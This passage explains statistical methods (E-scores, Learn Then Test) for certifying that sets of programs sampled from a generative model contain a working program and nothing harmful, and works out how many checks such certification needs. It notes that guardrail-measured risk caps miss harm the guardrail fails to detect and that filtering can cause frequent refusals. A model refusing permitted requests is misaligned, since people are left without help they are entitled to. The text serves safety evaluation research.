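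- **E-scores:** At an error level fixed in advance, they limit the probability that any incorrect response remains. If "incorrect" means harmful, the same proof applies to a set of sampled programs.
- **Learn Then Test:** The user computes one p-value for the miss rate and another for the rate of harmful sets, and certifies a setting only if the larger one passes. This needs no extra correction, because a bad setting must exceed at least one of the two limits.

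These limits can conflict with coverage, because a harm filter may remove the only working program. If at most 10% of the final sets lack a working program and at most 5% contain something harmful, at least 85% of prompts get a set with a working program and nothing harmful. When the harm scores are poor, there may be no setting that meets both limits.

Some published safety guarantees cover less than this. *C-SafeGen* (2026) caps risk as measured by a guardrail model, so the cap excludes harm that the guardrail doesn't detect. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies several filters to a single response in order of priority. Its guarantee limits the downsides of filtering, such as frequent refusals, but not the harm in responses that pass the filters.

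Calibrating for harm also takes many checks when harm is rare. A judge looking for a working program can stop at the first one, but ruling out harm means checking every candidate. By the calculation used earlier for document filters, certifying that at most 1% of sets contain a harmful program takes 299 clean sets in a row, or 5,980 checks with 20 programs per set. Even if the true rate were 0.5%, the team would get such a run only 22% of the time.
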